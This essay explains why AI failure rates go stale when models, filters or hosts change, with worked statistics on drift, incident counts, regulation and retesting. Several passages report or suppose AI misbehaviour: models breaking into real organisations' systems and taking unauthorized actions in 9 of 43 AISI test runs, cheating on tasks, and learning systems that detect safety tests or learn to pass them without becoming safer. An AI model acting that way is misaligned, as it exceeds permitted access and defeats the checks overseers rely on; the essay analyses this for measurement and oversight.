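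The same model can also differ between companies that host it. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't have, and most hosts don't disclose whether they have compressed a model's weights to save memory. One host, Replicate, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the version hasn't changed. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that such a check is technically possible.

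Their study measures what companies disclose, so it can't show how often companies make silent changes or how large they are. One person did the scoring, although a co-author then audited the evidence. A separate audit presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reached the same conclusion for 13 developers and hosts. It also included four small experiments, one of which repeated its requests over 30 days under settings meant to remove random variation. Behavior varied over time, between languages and between hosts of the same DeepSeek model. Without a public link to a fixed version, outsiders couldn't determine the cause.

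A customer estimating a return period needs to know the date of a model change as much as the model's name. Suppose a customer records 300,000 answers without a failure and concludes that the failure rate is below 10 in a million. If the provider replaced the model after the first 200,000, only the last 100,000 answers describe the current one, and the upper limit on its failure rate is 30 in a million. A customer who doesn't know about the replacement will keep using 10 in a million.

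One product can also contain several models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. When Anthropic launched the first pair, it tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behavior and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar. This inference is reasonable for the shared model's tendencies, but users of the two products may see different failure rates. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, noted that Fable 5 passed a broad range of biology questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. For those questions, the relevant failure rate is that of Opus 4.8.

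Companies disclose some quick changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appeared on June 9, and by June 11 the company had revised it to describe a new version of one safeguard. Outside testers have a related problem before release. METR (2026) published its results on Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but its observations dated from September 23 and concerned a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". To apply those results to the released model, a reader would need to know what Anthropic changed between the snapshot and the release.

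A customer can look for unannounced changes by sending the same requests every week. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing the risks of deployed systems, suggests a simple measure of drift between versions t and t + 1:

D = P[g_t(x) ≠ g_(t+1)(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives for request x, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a human. On the protein questions, D was 0 between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and 23/141, or 16 percent, between 4.6 and 4.7. D would easily detect a change of that size, but it does not measure changes in the content of an answer, and it detects rare failures poorly. If a failure's rate rose from one in a million to one in 10,000, D would rise by only about 0.0001, and a weekly check of 1,000 requests would probably not show the increase.

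### Systems that learn from their users

Unlike the systems discussed so far, a system that learns during use has no version that stays fixed until someone replaces it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. If a chatbot instead looks up notes about earlier conversations, someone can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful behavior from a model's weights.

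Such a system could become less safe even if nobody attacks it. Suppose it refuses a request, the user replies that they are a security professional, and it then helps. If most of these users are honest and satisfied, the system learns to give way when people object, and its refusals gradually weaken. It might also learn to recognize safety tests by their formal style and be more careful in them than elsewhere.

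A measured failure rate then goes out of date. If the rate starts at one in a million and grows by 1 percent a day, it doubles in 70 days and is six times as high after six months. More testing before release wouldn't prevent this. If the system learns separately for each customer, the developer also can't pool the results, because 1,000 trials of one customer's copy without a failure are only weak evidence about another's.

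The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that regulators could require new tests once a system has moved a set distance from the tested version, or that developers could keep the parts responsible for safety separate from the parts that learn. The first idea depends on how distance is measured. As the KL divergence calculations showed, a small average change can allow a rare failure to become far more common. The Initiative also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind a model's refusals survive each update, but it says the tools for doing so don't exist yet. In January 2026, it thought the leading models were still some way from large-scale learning of this kind.

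### Counting incidents without counting use

If tests can't keep up with a changing system, it is tempting to rely on what goes wrong in the world. Public databases collect news reports of AI incidents, but a count of incidents is not a rate. The expected number of incidents in a database is

I = n · r · s

where n is the exposure, r the failure rate per trial and s the chance that a failure gets reported. The return period is 1/r, or n · s/I. Suppose a database lists 12 incidents from a system that answered a billion queries in a year. If people reported every failure, the return period is about 83 million queries. If they reported one in a hundred, it is about 830,000. Someone who knows neither n nor s can't calculate it at all.

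Self-driving cars show how misleading incident counts can be. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision and the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with incidents that a public database had collected from the media. The monthly numbers had a correlation of only 0.12, or 0.20 after allowing for delays in media coverage. The number of media-reported incidents stayed about flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the number per million miles appeared to fall, although that decline was not statistically significant.

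Most AI systems have no equivalent of the mileage reports. For faked videos and images, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate exposure from the number of people who had bookmarked the software on GitHub, which may indicate interest in the tools but isn't a count of uses.

Even a company with complete records has to choose the right denominator for its failure rate. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organizations' real systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, which would give a rate of one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. The company then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as severe. Dividing the four cases by that number gives a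 rate of one in 120 million.

Neither figure is a useful return period. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered no opportunity for such an intrusion, so counting them makes the model look safer without any test of whether it is. All four cases came from tests by one partner, which had told the models they were in a simulation, while a configuration error left them connected to the internet. The return period should therefore be calculated from the number of runs with that error.

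A similar failure looks very common when we count only the runs where it could happen. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of 43 runs of the AISI test in which it attacked real people. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that the public version has. The rate of about one in five is for that setup. It would be wrong to apply it to ordinary users, or to apply the rate of one in 120 million to the next security test.

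### What the rules require after a change

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the European Union's AI Act. Under the code, developers of models that could pose the most serious risks should update their risk report when the model's abilities, tendencies or uses change materially. For their most capable models, they should also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions.

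Abraham and Bucknall object that European rules use terms such as "material change" without saying how much a system's behavior must change. The European Commission gives a rough threshold for a substantial modification, but it measures computing power and applies mainly to fine-tuning. A new filter or system prompt requires no training, so it would not reach that threshold even if it greatly changed the failure rate.

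The US Food and Drug Administration approves some changes to medical AI in advance. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits a program that detects tumors and needs retraining for a new type of scanner. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general chatbot, because nobody can list all its uses. The plan also doesn't make rare failures easier to find.

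AI developers have their own safety frameworks, which leave more to judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues partly by comparison with Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had rated as very low. The company judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new worrying tendencies. This informally gives a new version credit for an older one's record. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. One limitation the report states is that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The jumps in cheating rates are a reason to take that limitation seriously, although cheating is a much more common and less serious failure.

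### Retesting after a change or all the time

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace the vague terms:

- A large change in abilities or refusals on a fixed set of tests, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full new evaluation.
- A smaller drift in behavior would require the developer to update its documentation.
- A change to a component, such as a filter, a system prompt or the tools a model can use, would require public disclosure within a set time.

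Triggers direct testing to the changes most likely to matter, and a developer can run the tests before users receive the new version. They also set the date for starting a new record. Their main weakness is that a trigger based on common behavior can miss a change in rare failures. A refusal test containing only dangerous protein questions would not have set off a trigger for Opus 4.7. Developers might also tune their models to the test set, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions and keeping some secret. Triggers also don't fire when the users change but the system stays the same.

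Continuous measurement can catch those changes, including unannounced ones. Suppose a developer grades 100,000 answers from live traffic every day. If a failure rate jumps from one in a million to one in 10,000, the sample goes from one failure every ten days to ten a day, and the developer will notice almost immediately. If the rate only doubles, the developer would need 24 million answers from each side of the change to detect it. Each set would take 240 days to collect, which is longer than many models stay in use.

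Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A weekly test at the usual 5 percent significance level will give at least one false alarm in 93 percent of years if nothing changes. A stricter level reduces false alarms but makes real changes slower to detect. If a system learns during use, the tests could become training data, and the system might learn to pass them without becoming safer.

The cost of testing a version depends mostly on how rare the failure is. The attempts in the cheating study cost about 5.5 cents each. At that price, the three million failure-free attempts needed to show that a failure is rarer than one in a million would cost about $165,000 for each version, and far more if people graded them by hand. A large developer can afford $165,000 at every release, but testing every week for one kind of failure in one kind of task would cost about $8.6 million a year.

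It therefore makes sense to run large tests when a developer plans a change and small, continuous ones in between to watch for sudden jumps. Outside testers can help with this monitoring, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms of use that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. They recommend a legal exemption for testing in the public interest. Without one, people who need to know whether a system has changed may not be allowed to check.
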